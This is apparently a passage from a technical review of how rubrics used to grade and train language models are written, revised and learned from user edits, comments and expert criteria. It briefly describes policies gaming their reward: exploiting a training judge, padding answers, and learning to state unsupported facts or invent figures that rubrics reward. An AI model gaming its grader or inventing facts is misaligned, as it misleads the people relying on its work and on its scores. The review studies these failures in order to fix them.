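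EvoRS can also change how criteria are combined into a score. If a new criterion about sources is averaged with all the others, it may barely lower the score of an answer full of invented statistics, whereas a fixed penalty would lower it sharply. On CoSER, a role-playing test graded by three language models, the full method raised the policy's score from 60.9 to 65.7. Changing only the criteria raised it to 61.2. Training with the final scoring system from the start produced a score of 60.6, which is good evidence that the sequence of revisions mattered and not just the quality of the last one.

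HarnessRL, a system by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), adds a stricter test. When it replaces a criterion that rewards the wrong thing, the new version must lower the average score of the stored answers. This guards against a looser rubric, which would raise scores without any improvement in the work. Passing the test doesn't show that a criterion is good, since a needlessly harsh one would lower scores too.

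### Whether a criterion that separates answers finds the better ones

All these methods value criteria that separate answers, and RACE and EvoRubrics reward their rubric writers for producing them. But in the example of the eight bus reports, "identifies the routes a bus could complete in January" and "uses numbered headings" would restore the same signal if each split the reports four and four, even though only the first criterion would help the council.

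Wang and colleagues measured how often a rubric draws wrong distinctions between answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on fixed rubrics and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, compare pairs of its answers without seeing the rubric. The training reward gave equal scores to 27.6 percent of the pairs and agreed with Claude's ranking on 38.4 percent. On the remaining 34.0 percent, it separated the answers but disagreed with Claude's ranking, and in 19.8 percent it reversed the order. Misleading distinctions were therefore more common than ties. Two people who ranked 240 groups of answers agreed with Claude nearly as closely as they agreed with each other (correlations of 0.80 and 0.79, against 0.84).

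With HarnessRL, the misleading share fell to 27.2 percent and agreement rose to 48.9 percent. When the reward gave the two answers in a pair different scores, its ranking matched Claude's 64 percent of the time, up from 53 percent. The model's average score rose from 57.8 to 64.5 on the five kinds of task it trained on, and from 43.9 to 49.8 on outside benchmarks. But HarnessRL also chooses which tasks the model practises and gives it hints. The version that only revised rubrics scored 61.2 on the training tasks and 47.2 on the outside benchmarks.

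The researchers also compared twelve training methods. Final scores on the training domains correlated more strongly with the share of answer pairs ranked correctly (0.91) than with how rarely answers tied at high scores (0.59).

A comparison in *EvoRS* suggests the same. On the role-playing task, an earlier method called RLER, which adds criteria drawn from the policy's current answers, produced more than twice as much variation in scores as EvoRS. But the model it trained ended at 59.6, below its score of 60.9 before training.

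A rubric writer can pick up a bad criterion. Rezaei and colleagues regard one addition to the limewater answer, that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, as a desirable feature that the original rubric overlooked. The claim is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A writer that made it a criterion would train the policy to repeat the error.

The formal argument for adding criteria has the same gap. Rezaei and colleagues assume that a complete list of true criteria exists and that the rubric contains part of it. They prove that the update from the rubric differs from the ideal update by at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding a true criterion lowers that limit. But the proof assumes that the rubric contains only true criteria, and a false one raises the limit by its own weight.

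A more specific weakness of RACE is that it rewards the writer for preserving the old rubric's ordering, even where that rubric put a padded report slightly ahead of a useful one. When the old scores are exactly equal, as with the eight reports, a fixed tie-breaking rule determines which answer the writer should favour, so the resulting signal is unrelated to quality.

Still, rewarding rubrics for separating answers produced more than noise in practice. Chen and colleagues tested RACE's rubrics on JudgeBench, where each pair contains a known better answer, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The rubrics scored 62.2 percent, compared with 57.9 percent for rubrics from a method that alternates on a fixed schedule. Rubrics also need some ability to separate answers. But a misleading criterion makes the policy worse, while a tie only wastes computation, so skipping tied answers is safer than adopting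 a new criterion that nobody can vouch for.

### Drift, and what ties a writer to human judgement

A trained rubric writer can drift, so that its criteria gradually come to serve its own reward and stop reflecting what people want. Ding and colleagues tested a version of EvoRubrics without the physicians' rubrics. Its writer earned rewards for separation, variety, and how much the policy's answers improved under the writer's own criteria. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model as percentages, except for MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10.

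| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Warm-up on another model's answers | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Fixed physicians' rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics without physicians' rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |
| EvoRubrics with physicians' rubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |

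When trained without the physicians' rubrics, the model improved on HealthBench but scored below its untrained version on the other three tests: RaR-Medicine, which has medical questions with different rubrics; MT-Bench, which tests conversation; and FollowBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions.

Something other than drift may have caused those losses. The fixed physicians' rubrics led to similar losses, and the warm-up had already caused most of the fall on RaR-Medicine and FollowBench. However, the table shows that, of the two writers, only the one with the physicians' rubrics helped the policy recover.

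Ding and colleagues also see drift in the writer's own abilities. On safety questions, rubrics from the version without physicians' rubrics picked the better answer 53.8 percent of the time, compared with 28.8 percent for the untrained model. They attribute this to the emphasis on safety in medical data. But the model had reached 57.5 percent after the warm-up, so the writer's later training cannot explain the rise. Drift is a reasonable concern, and Ding and colleagues warn that a writer and policy built on the same model may reinforce each other's biases, but this experiment offers only modest evidence of drift.

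Revisions can also undo earlier ones. Late in training, a version of HarnessRL with no memory of past changes and no test of new ones reversed a recent change to the same criterion in 22.3 percent of its rubric updates. With both memory and testing, it did so in 1.6 percent. Three people reviewed 200 of the full system's updates, and the majority judged that 82.5 percent addressed the fault they were meant to fix.

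The methods differ widely in how closely they depend on human judgement:

| Method | Link to human judgement during training | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | Human-written criteria stay in every rubric | Human-written rubrics and public benchmarks |
| EvoRubrics | Half of the writer's reward depends on physicians' rubrics | Physicians' rubrics and three other tests, with the training judge |
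| RACE | None | Questions with known answers |
| RubricArmor | None; a model confirms each fault | Answer pairs with a known preference, and model-graded answers |
| EvoRS | None; a model proposes changes and software compares them | Writing and role play, graded by three models |
| HarnessRL | Some starting criteria keep their wording and their share of the score | Starting rubrics with the training judge, and five outside benchmarks |

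Keeping the human criteria is a weak safeguard because added criteria dilute them. The general questions in Rezaei and colleagues' data had about ten human-written criteria each, so eight additions make up more than 40 percent of the list. HarnessRL prevents this dilution by giving its protected criteria a fixed share of the total weight. But language models wrote many of its starting rubrics, and in those cases the protected criteria reflect a model's judgement rather than a person's.

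EvoRubrics has the most direct link, because its writer loses reward when its advice stops helping on the physicians' rubrics. Its evaluation is less independent, since the same judge graded answers in training and testing. A policy that had learned to exploit that judge would score well in both. All six papers rely on automatic grading for their main results, so none of the reported gains shows that people would find the answers more useful. People's edits to an agent's work could provide some of that evidence.

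### Keeping scores comparable across versions

The new criterion split the eight bus reports and lowered their average from 0.9 to 0.833, although the reports themselves had not changed. If the policy trains further and its next reports average 0.87, it has improved by 0.037 over the regraded reports. Comparing 0.87 with the original 0.9 would make this gain look like a decline, because the stricter rubric alone lowered the average by 0.067.

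Something similar happened with one HarnessRL training question about the properties of filter paper. Between steps 130 and 260, the average reward fell from 100 to 32.8, while Claude's rating of answer quality rose from 58.1 to 61.0. A plot of the reward alone would have made the training look like a failure.

The remedy is mostly careful record-keeping. Developers can number every version of a rubric and store each score with the version, judge and formula that produced it. They also need to save the outputs so they can regrade them later. When the rubric changes, they can grade a sample of old outputs under the new version and a sample of new outputs under the old one. Doing both matters because the new criteria often describe habits of the latest policy, and earlier policies were not trained to meet them.

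A judge's scores also vary from one grading to the next. Wang and colleagues graded the same answers repeatedly under the same rubric and found that the average score could shift by about 3 points out of 100 by chance. HarnessRL therefore ignores smaller effects when it tests a repair to a misleading criterion. Anyone who regrades old work needs a similar estimate of chance variation before interpreting a small change in scores.

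Regrading puts scores on one scale but does not show whether the new rubric is better. To test that, developers need a set of human-graded outputs withheld from both the policy and the rubric writer. If the new rubric matches the human grades less closely than the old one did, the revision has made things worse, however well it separates answers. The set will become dated as the policy's writing changes. People can grade newer outputs under the same instructions, but the original set should stay unchanged so that developers can still compare the rubric with earlier versions.

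Public benchmarks face the same problem. In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the tasks behind its time-horizon estimates. It changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, were easy to hack or had faulty scoring. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the new version so that readers could compare them. It changed its evaluation software at the same time, so it is harder to tell how much of the change in each estimate came from the tasks.

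Version numbers are especially important when a rubric has compulsory criteria. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding benchmark built with more than 20 open-source maintainers. Each task took 40 hours of work. A solution's score is a weighted total of rubric items, but it drops to zero if the solution fails any "blocker", a criterion that a maintainer would insist on before accepting the code. Suppose a solution earns 9 points out of 10 and misses only a naming convention. If a revision made that convention a blocker, the same solution's score would drop from 0.9 to 0.

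Cognition has since released a revised version, and Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierCode 1.1*, uses only scores from that revision. Both versions have a 100-task subset called Main and a 150-task subset called Extended, so a score labelled only "FrontierCode Main" could come from either version.

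## Criteria learned from edits, comments and user feedback

Methods that rewrite rubrics by comparing a model's answers omit feedback from the people who use the work. Those people record what is wrong with it whenever they delete a paragraph, rewrite a sentence or write a comment such as "which routes?" in the margin.

A user's correction can reveal a criterion that nobody would have put in a rubric. According to *The Verification Horizon*, people often cannot state everything they expect from a program until they see one that falls short. In *Edit Recommendation*, Kikuta (2026) had language models predict the changes users asked for in real chat logs. Some requests were inherently hard to predict, and those are the ones developers can learn the most from.

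### What a deleted paragraph can mean

Suppose an agent's report to the council says that electric buses in a neighbouring city "sailed through" last winter, and the officer who asked for the report deletes the paragraph. The officer may have found the report too long, known that the claim was wrong, thought another city's buses were off-topic, or disliked the breezy tone. Each reason suggests a different criterion, and adopting the wrong one would penalise good paragraphs in later reports.

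Further edits narrow the choice:

| What the officer does next | Too long | Wrong | Off-topic | Wrong tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a longer paragraph on charging alone | less likely | – | – | – |
| Keeps a plainly worded comparison with the same city in the next report | – | – | less likely | – |
| Changes "a whopping £4 million" to "£4 million" | – | – | – | more likely |

Tone is now the best explanation, but the claim may still have been wrong, since none of these edits is evidence of how the buses coped. A replacement would have been more informative than a deletion. If the officer had changed "sailed through" to "completed 94 percent of their journeys in", that edit alone would have suggested a preference for precise, sober wording and made the off-topic explanation unlikely.

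### PRELUDE and CIPHER

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, automated this kind of inference. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a hidden preference lies behind a user's edits and that a model can describe it in words. CIPHER is the algorithm that does so. It doesn't retrain the model, and it repeats five steps:

1. The model writes a draft, such as a summary of a document.
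2. The user edits the draft.
3. If the edit is larger than a set threshold, the model writes down a preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, brief". If the edit is smaller, the software keeps the preference that guided the draft.
4. The software stores the preference with a numerical representation of the document's meaning.
5. When the next document arrives, the software retrieves the preferences stored with the most similar earlier documents, and the model merges them into one description to guide the new draft.

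Storing preferences by context matters because the same person may want bullet points in working notes and full sentences in a letter. The user can also read the stored descriptions and correct them.

The measure of success is edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the edited version. Deleting a 60-token paragraph adds 60 to the distance, while correcting one wrong digit in the price of the buses may add only 1, although the council would care far more about the digit. Edit distance is therefore a rough guide to the user's labour but a poor guide to how serious the faults were.

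Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with GPT-4 on 200 summaries and 200 emails. Each kind of source material had its own hidden user preference, such as questions and answers for film reviews. The table gives the total edit distance, averaged over three runs, for the best version of CIPHER on each task.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
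| Five similar past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by nearly a third for summaries and by 73 percent for emails. Using a single preference for every document made the summaries worse than no learning, probably because a preference for one kind of document was applied to the others. The stored descriptions became more specific with further edits. After 12 rounds, CIPHER had inferred only that the user wanted film reviews to be clear, concise and factual. By round 123, it had inferred that the user wanted a question-and-answer format.

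A low edit distance does not prove that the software has learned the user's preferences. The version of CIPHER that needed the least editing on emails wrote a description closest to the true preference in only 36 percent of rounds, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The other versions reached 44 to 49 percent but needed more editing.

The main weakness is that GPT-4 also simulated the user. It was given the hidden preference, checked every draft against it, and rewrote only the drafts that didn't satisfy it. Real users may be unsure what they want, skip drafts, or leave text they dislike unedited. Three people later edited a small set of summaries. The total edit distance was 211 for CIPHER's summaries and 98 for those written with the true preference. But the researchers told these people which preference to apply, so the check did not test CIPHER on anyone's own taste.

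### Why copying an edited text can mislead

Developers can also use edits to train the model itself. The simplest way is to have the model imitate the edited versions, which assumes that each editor finished improving the text.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with two kinds of simulated editor. Thorough editors corrected everything that conflicted with their preferences, while partial editors corrected a random selection. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the edits, then measured how much a thorough editor still had to change. The figures are edit distances divided by draft length, so lower is better.

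| Training | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation worked well for summaries when the editors were thorough, but it barely worked when they fixed only some of the problems. If an editor deletes a glib paragraph but leaves a muddled introduction, imitation teaches the model to write muddled introductions. Training the model to prefer the edited version assumes only that the edit was an improvement. This worked better than imitation for emails, but it made summaries worse when the editors were thorough. Combining the two objectives produced by far the best summaries, though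 not the best emails. Models trained on preferences also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions before measuring the results.

Real edits can also add information that the model never had. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 notes from Abridge, a company whose software drafts medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The notes covered more than 50 specialties, and the researchers estimated that over 45 percent of the edited ones contained information that the model's input did not support. A doctor may add something seen during an examination or heard from a colleague. Even if the addition is correct, a model that learns to imitate it learns to state things it cannot know. A rubric inferred from such edits would have the same problem, because an agent could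 meet some of its criteria only by inventing facts.

Because the company's records are private, the researchers used public hospital records for a training experiment. Small models drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match the summaries clinicians had written. The edits were therefore artificial, although the facts they added came from clinicians.

Training on the raw edits made the models' summaries more similar to the clinicians' but less accurate. For one model, a score for overlap in medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays and found that the records better supported the untrained model's summary in eight of them.

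The remedy was to split each revision into edits that each had a single reason, and to undo the unsupported ones before training. The nurse practitioners then judged the trained model's summaries at least as well supported as the untrained model's for nine of the ten stays. The filter is not very precise, since the model that sorted the edits agreed with clinicians only about 78 percent of the time on whether an edit had support. Some of the "unsupported" facts may also have come from notes missing from the public records.

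### Comments that name the fault

A margin comment can make an edit much less ambiguous by stating the concern behind it. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki et al., 2026) describes a method for turning a collection of such comments into a rubric.

A language model first reads the expert comments and infers an initial rubric. Each criterion specifies when it applies, what concern to raise and in how much detail, how it is separated from neighbouring criteria, and what a typical comment looks like. A model then receives the rubric and a passage that an expert commented on, predicts the comment, and lists the criteria it used. A judge scores how well the prediction matches the real comment, from 0 to 10. Another model revises the rubric based on the mismatches, and the cycle repeats for ten rounds.

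Suppose the officer highlights "batteries perform less well in cold weather" and writes "Which of our routes does this affect?" The initial rubric requires evidence for claims, so the model predicts the comment "Add a source." The mismatch shows that the criterion is too broad for this passage. The revised rubric might keep it for factual claims and add a criterion that the report should apply general statements like this one to local routes.

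The researchers tested the method on nine tasks. The scores below measure how well its predictions matched the expert or reference comments on held-out documents.

| Guidance for the model | Two tasks with real comments | Seven tasks with synthetic comments | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 5.49 | 2.16 | 2.90 |
| Initial rubric | 5.88 | 4.31 | 4.66 |
| Refined rubric | 6.07 | 4.60 | 4.93 |

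The initial rubric produced most of the gain, adding 1.76 points, and ten rounds of revision added another 0.27. Showing the model three similar past comments instead of a rubric gave a score of 3.97, so organising the comments into criteria worked better than looking up examples.

The improvement was also much smaller with real comments, at about 0.6 points compared with 2.4 for synthetic ones. In the seven synthetic tasks, a language model wrote the comments from existing rubrics, so there was certainly a rubric to recover. Real reviewers may be less consistent. The two real tasks, reviews of research proposals and of essays, also started from higher scores. Two tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

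On six of the synthetic tasks, the refined rubrics scored 1.2 points out of 10 higher than the initial ones for covering the original criteria, but they also included slightly more criteria that did not belong. After a model revised poor drafts three times using the refined rubrics, the drafts met 4.30 more of the original criteria, compared with 4.03 more using the initial rubrics and 3.41 more using none. A language model did all the scoring, and Yoshida and colleagues say its agreement with people needs further checking.

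The method is always given the passage that the expert marked, which limits the use of such a rubric as a reward. The method learns what to say about a passage but does not test whether the expert would have commented on it at all. A judge using the learned rubric might therefore object to sentences that the expert would have left alone.

### Learning from finished expert writing

Developers may not need edits or comments where experts have published good examples. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a Meta study of AI agents that do research, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) took published computer science papers, removed one section from each, and had models write a replacement of the same length. Judges that compared the two versions without a rubric preferred the model's version in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of cases. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 designed, they preferred the model's version every time.

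The researchers then tuned the instructions from which a model writes a rubric for each paper. In each round, another model saw where the rubrics had ranked the model's section above the expert's, and revised the instructions to widen the gap in the expert's favour. On papers held back from tuning, the expert's average lead went from −4.2 points to a peak of +2.76 in the fifth of seven rounds. Lower marks for the model (from 7.6 to 2.7) contributed more than higher marks for the experts (from 3.4 to 5.0). (Li and colleagues don't explain why those final averages are only 2.3 points apart.)

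The initial rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so a section scored higher for restating the whole paper and lost marks for sensible omissions. The researchers call such a section a "mini-paper". Mahmoud and colleagues found the same bias towards added content in medical rubrics. The tuned rubrics rewarded sections that kept to their own purpose and were selective about detail.

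Li and colleagues have some evidence that a rubric tuned to separate people from models does more than detect the habits of models. When they sorted human-written papers by quality, the best-written papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points and the worst-written by 0.37. A rubric that only detected human authorship should have favoured both groups about equally.

Training exposed weaknesses that tuning had missed. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model on the tuned rubrics, tuned a second set of rubrics against the trained model, and then trained the model again. They kept a third set for testing. Scores are scaled so that the expert's section earns 10.

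| Model | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics (not used in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After the first round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After the second round | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, for comparison | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

After the first round, the model beat the experts on the rubrics it had trained on but did much worse than before on the second set. Another round of tuning and training fixed this. Li and colleagues rank models by their lowest score on the three sets. By that measure, their model leads Opus 5.5 by 9.6 to 9.4, but the two are level on the only rubrics their model had not trained on.

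In a blind test on sections from their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. That is encouraging, but they were judging a method they had designed, and the test did not compare the model with human writers. The team also trained a model to continue stories. Its rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors. Adding a program that compared features such as sentence length with the human text brought the average down to 20 without changing the rubric score, so the rubric evidently did not penalize long sentences.

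### Users' replies as training signals

Most users of a coding agent simply reply to it, rather than marking up its work or supplying a perfect version. The Qwen team collected 125,528 conversations between a coding assistant and senior software engineers at its company, and treated each reply as a judgment of the assistant's previous response. For example, "Still doesn't work" is a complaint, and a pasted error message is a less direct one.

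A language model labelled each reply positive, neutral or negative. It had to quote the words that justified the label and choose neutral when in doubt. Not counting the messages that opened conversations, 76.6 percent of replies were neutral, 20.0 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive. Engineers rarely praised good work and usually just asked for the next thing. More than half of the complaints were about faulty execution, and about a fifth were about a misunderstood request.

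The team compared three ways of training on these conversations. The first imitated every response equally. The second gave responses that drew praise a weight of 1.2 and those that drew complaints a weight of 0.8. The third, called Span-KTO, can push the model away from a bad response as well as towards a good one. It scores each response by how much more probable training has made it:

score = sum over the response's tokens of (log-probability in the current model − log-probability in the original model)

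Relative to a running average, training raises this score for responses that drew praise and lowers it for those that drew complaints. Training still uses neutral responses as examples to imitate.

| Benchmark | Equal imitation | Span-KTO |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| Aone-bench (the company's own coding tasks) | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| OctoBench (following instructions in coding projects) | 62.3% | 67.4% |

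Span-KTO also gained 7.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and had the best score on SWE-Bench Pro. Changing the weights helped less, adding only 1 point on SWE-bench Verified, although it came within half a point of Span-KTO on OctoBench. Across the three SWE-bench tests, imitating everything equally gave an average of 41.8 percent. Giving responses that drew complaints a weight of 0.8 raised the average to 44.4 percent, but a weight of zero lowered it to 37.2 percent. A response that annoys the user can still contain a lot of competent work, so discarding it wastes useful examples.

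These comparisons show that the labels added something beyond the conversations themselves, but they don't show how much users' experience improved, because most of the benchmarks grade finished code with tests. A separate analysis by a judge measures that experience more closely. On SWE-bench Verified tasks that the models failed to solve, the judge scored the Span-KTO model 34.5 percent higher for efficiency and 26.5 percent higher for communication. These differences could matter a good deal to an engineer who has to take over when the agent fails.

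### What edits and replies leave out

Users may not approve of the text they leave unedited, because they may not have read it. Suppose a report has 100 paragraphs, 20 of them faulty, and the officer reads half of the report and fixes every fault there. If the faults are evenly spread, 90 paragraphs remain untouched and 10 of those, or 11 percent, are faulty, compared with 20 percent of the original draft. CIPHER still treats a small edit as confirmation of the preference it used, and the Qwen team's method imitates responses that drew neutral replies. Training that compares the draft with the edited version is less prone to this error, because unchanged text appears in both versions and mostly doesn't favour either. A developer could also have someone check a random sample of untouched passages.

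Editors also tend to fix the faults that take little effort. Changing "whopping" takes a second, while correcting a wrong assumption in the ten-year cost estimate may mean redoing the whole calculation. The officer might abandon the draft instead, leaving no edit. Misra and colleagues' partial editors do not capture this, because they skipped faults at random and so corrected each kind some of the time. If real editors never correct a certain kind of fault, no number of edits will reveal it. Comments partly solve this, since writing "this assumes diesel prices stay flat" takes little longer than changing a word. People responsible for a document also sometimes make the harder fixes, as the doctors did when they added missing facts to their notes.

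Users differ too, and a rubric that averages their edits may suit none of them. Jeong and colleagues tried to separate edits that most clinicians would want from those that reflect personal style. Their sorting model agreed with the experts on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on only 16. Removing the edits labelled personal made two of the three models more faithful to the records but weakened their match with the clinicians' summaries, so some of those edits were probably useful to everyone. Keeping separate preferences for each user avoids the averaging but leaves fewer edits from which to infer each user's preferences.

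The hardest problem is that a user can be pleased with work that serves them badly. If the officer already favours electric buses and deletes a sound paragraph about the cost of a new power supply, a method that learns from edits will learn to leave such paragraphs out. The next report will need less editing but be worse for the council. The Qwen team partly addresses this by having its labelling model record separately whether each user's verdict was fair. The model labelled 98.9 percent of the verdicts reasonable and about 0.8 percent of the complaints unfair. The team can discard the unfair complaints or give them less weight. But the model receives only a shortened record of the conversation, and a confident user who is wrong can look much like one who is right. The label helps least when the user is happy with bad work, because there may be no complaint to examine.

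## Human-written rubrics, and ways to combine them with learned criteria

Edits and complaints reveal only the faults that users notice and dislike. Experts can write criteria for other faults, including ones that users would welcome. HealthBench, the medical benchmark that many of these studies use for testing, uses expert-written criteria.

### How physicians wrote HealthBench

For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, most of which came from language models, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark. The median conversation has 11 criteria. Each criterion describes something an answer might do and is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these rubrics to grade Google's AI summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria it used, about 85 percent were written for a single conversation, and the rest came from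 a shared set. About 30 percent described something to avoid.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) prints one of the rubrics. It grades answers to a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit, who asks what to do if there are complications. Nine criteria, worth 75 points in total, reward advice such as arranging an urgent transfer and naming the warning signs. Five others deduct 10 points each for faults such as recommending manoeuvres that she cannot perform on herself. The score is the net points from all the criteria met, divided by the 75 positive points.

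This formula gives no credit for avoiding mistakes, but good advice can still make up for dangerous advice in the score. An answer that meets all nine positive criteria and also recommends pulling hard on the baby's head scores 65 ÷ 75, or 0.87.

### How far experts agree

HealthBench also includes physicians' verdicts on whether answers met 34 of the shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. This is worse than it sounds, because the physicians marked 77 percent of criteria as met, and two who did this at random would agree about 65 percent of the time.

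Physicians agreed with one another at a macro-F1 of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. GPT-4.1, the 2025 model that grades HealthBench, scored 0.709 against the physicians, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2 percent when nothing was uncertain and 13.4 percent when the medical question itself was uncertain. Giving graders fuller scenarios should therefore prevent some of the disagreement, although these categories explain only about 3 percent of its variation.

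Checking whether a criterion belongs in a rubric is separate from checking whether an answer meets it. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, independent experts reviewed the finished rubrics and agreed with 93.9 percent of the criteria. This supports the criteria that were included, but reviewers reading a list can easily overlook what is missing from it.

### What an expert author contributes

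*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of requirements that experts included and models missed. One user asks for code that translates every possible query from one database language to another, which is not realistic. The human rubric requires the answer to admit this and define what it does cover. The model's rubric requires software libraries the user never mentioned, and it favours an answer that falsely claims to handle everything. Another user asks what savings of 120,000 will come to after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewards correct arithmetic with an invented one.

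Experts can also plan for rare but serious faults, which users' edits are unlikely to reveal. If a fault occurs in one report in a thousand, there is an 82 percent chance that it appears in none of the 200 reports that users have edited.

An author can also record the reason for a criterion, which helps when the wording doesn't settle a case. Suppose the council's rubric requires a source for every figure so that officers can check it. A figure with a dead link technically has a source, but it should fail because officers can't use the link to check it.

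Finally, when a rubric has a named author, that person has the authority and duty to change it if it keeps rewarding bad advice. This argument is about responsibility and does not rest on a measured benefit, and experts can still write criteria that are wrong.

### What expert rubrics cost

Careful rubrics take a lot of work. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) describes how experts write them for Surge AI, a company that sells expert-made data. The expert reads several model answers to a prompt and restates what the user wants and why. After drafting a criterion, the expert grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the answer to change the correct verdict and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion prohibited alliteration, and the judge objected to the words "his heart", so the expert narrowed the criterion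 to deliberate poetic alliteration. A second expert reviews the work, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreement. The median prompt has 19 criteria.

Models write rubrics far faster than people do. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that generated and checked rubrics for 321 spreadsheet tasks in just under five hours.

### Criteria that change as people grade

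Expert criteria also change once people start using them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) named this "criteria drift". In its system, EvalGen, a language model suggested criteria and ways to check them, people graded some outputs, and the software kept the checks that best matched their grades. The users needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their minds about the criteria. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen. A council officer, for example, might not think of banning comparisons with cities that have mild winters until a report makes one. The study was small and qualitative, and its models are long out of date, but criteria drift comes from the people grading rather than the models.

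Grades from the start of a session may therefore follow different criteria from those at the end, so the early ones need rechecking. Developers also have to choose whether to write the rubric before or after seeing answers. Surge AI's experts read model answers first, which helps them notice faults. The *RubricBench* annotators wrote their criteria without seeing any answers, so that they could not tailor the criteria to the answers they would later compare. A developer can get most of both benefits by writing criteria after reading one set of outputs and testing them on another.

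People's strictness can change even when their criteria don't. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate an AI system's ideas in two waves, with a control idea in both. The researchers corrected each person's later ratings by subtracting the change in that person's rating of the control. Suppose an officer gives the agent's reports an average of 7 in both January and June, but rates the same old report 6 in January and 5 in June. The corrected June average is 8, so the agent has improved and the officer has become stricter. A single control gives only a rough correction, because one person's rating of one item can change by chance.

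### How closely models reproduce expert criteria

Dhole and Agichtein had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, write rubrics, mainly for HealthBench conversations. Without examples, the model missed 56 percent of the human criteria, and 56 percent of its own criteria matched nothing in the human rubric, as judged by an automatic similarity measure. Giving it rubrics for similar questions lowered both figures to about 41 percent, but it repeated itself more.

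The model's rubric for the woman in labour has a more basic fault. Five of its ten criteria deduct points for good behaviour, such as not playing down the urgency. The positive and negative points each total 17, so an answer that did everything right would score zero. This fault may explain why physician-written answers averaged −0.035 under the rubrics written without examples, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics. It has little to do with medical knowledge, and software could catch many such errors by checking the signs.

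It also shows that resemblance to human-written rubrics is a poor measure of a rubric's quality. Dhole and Agichtein trained one version of the model with rewards for resembling the physicians' rubrics. Its criteria were slightly closer in meaning to the physicians' than those of an untrained model given randomly chosen examples, but its rubrics produced scores that correlated less well with those from the physicians' rubrics (0.33, compared with 0.47). When the untrained model was given similar examples instead of random ones, the correlation was 0.55.

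In *ADARUBRIC*, Ding (2026) had five experts rate rubrics for 60 agent tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. Generated rubrics scored 4.3 for relevance, 4.2 for avoiding overlap and 4.1 for completeness, 0.2 to 0.4 points below expert-designed ones. A generic rubric of helpfulness, safety and fluency scored 1.6 for completeness.

The generated rubrics sometimes missed edge cases, such as what an agent should do when a website requires proof that it is human or limits how often it can send requests. Average ratings can understate these gaps because leaving out a rarely needed criterion lowers a rubric's rating only slightly, even though the rubric fails when that criterion matters.

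### Whether expert rubrics grade and train better

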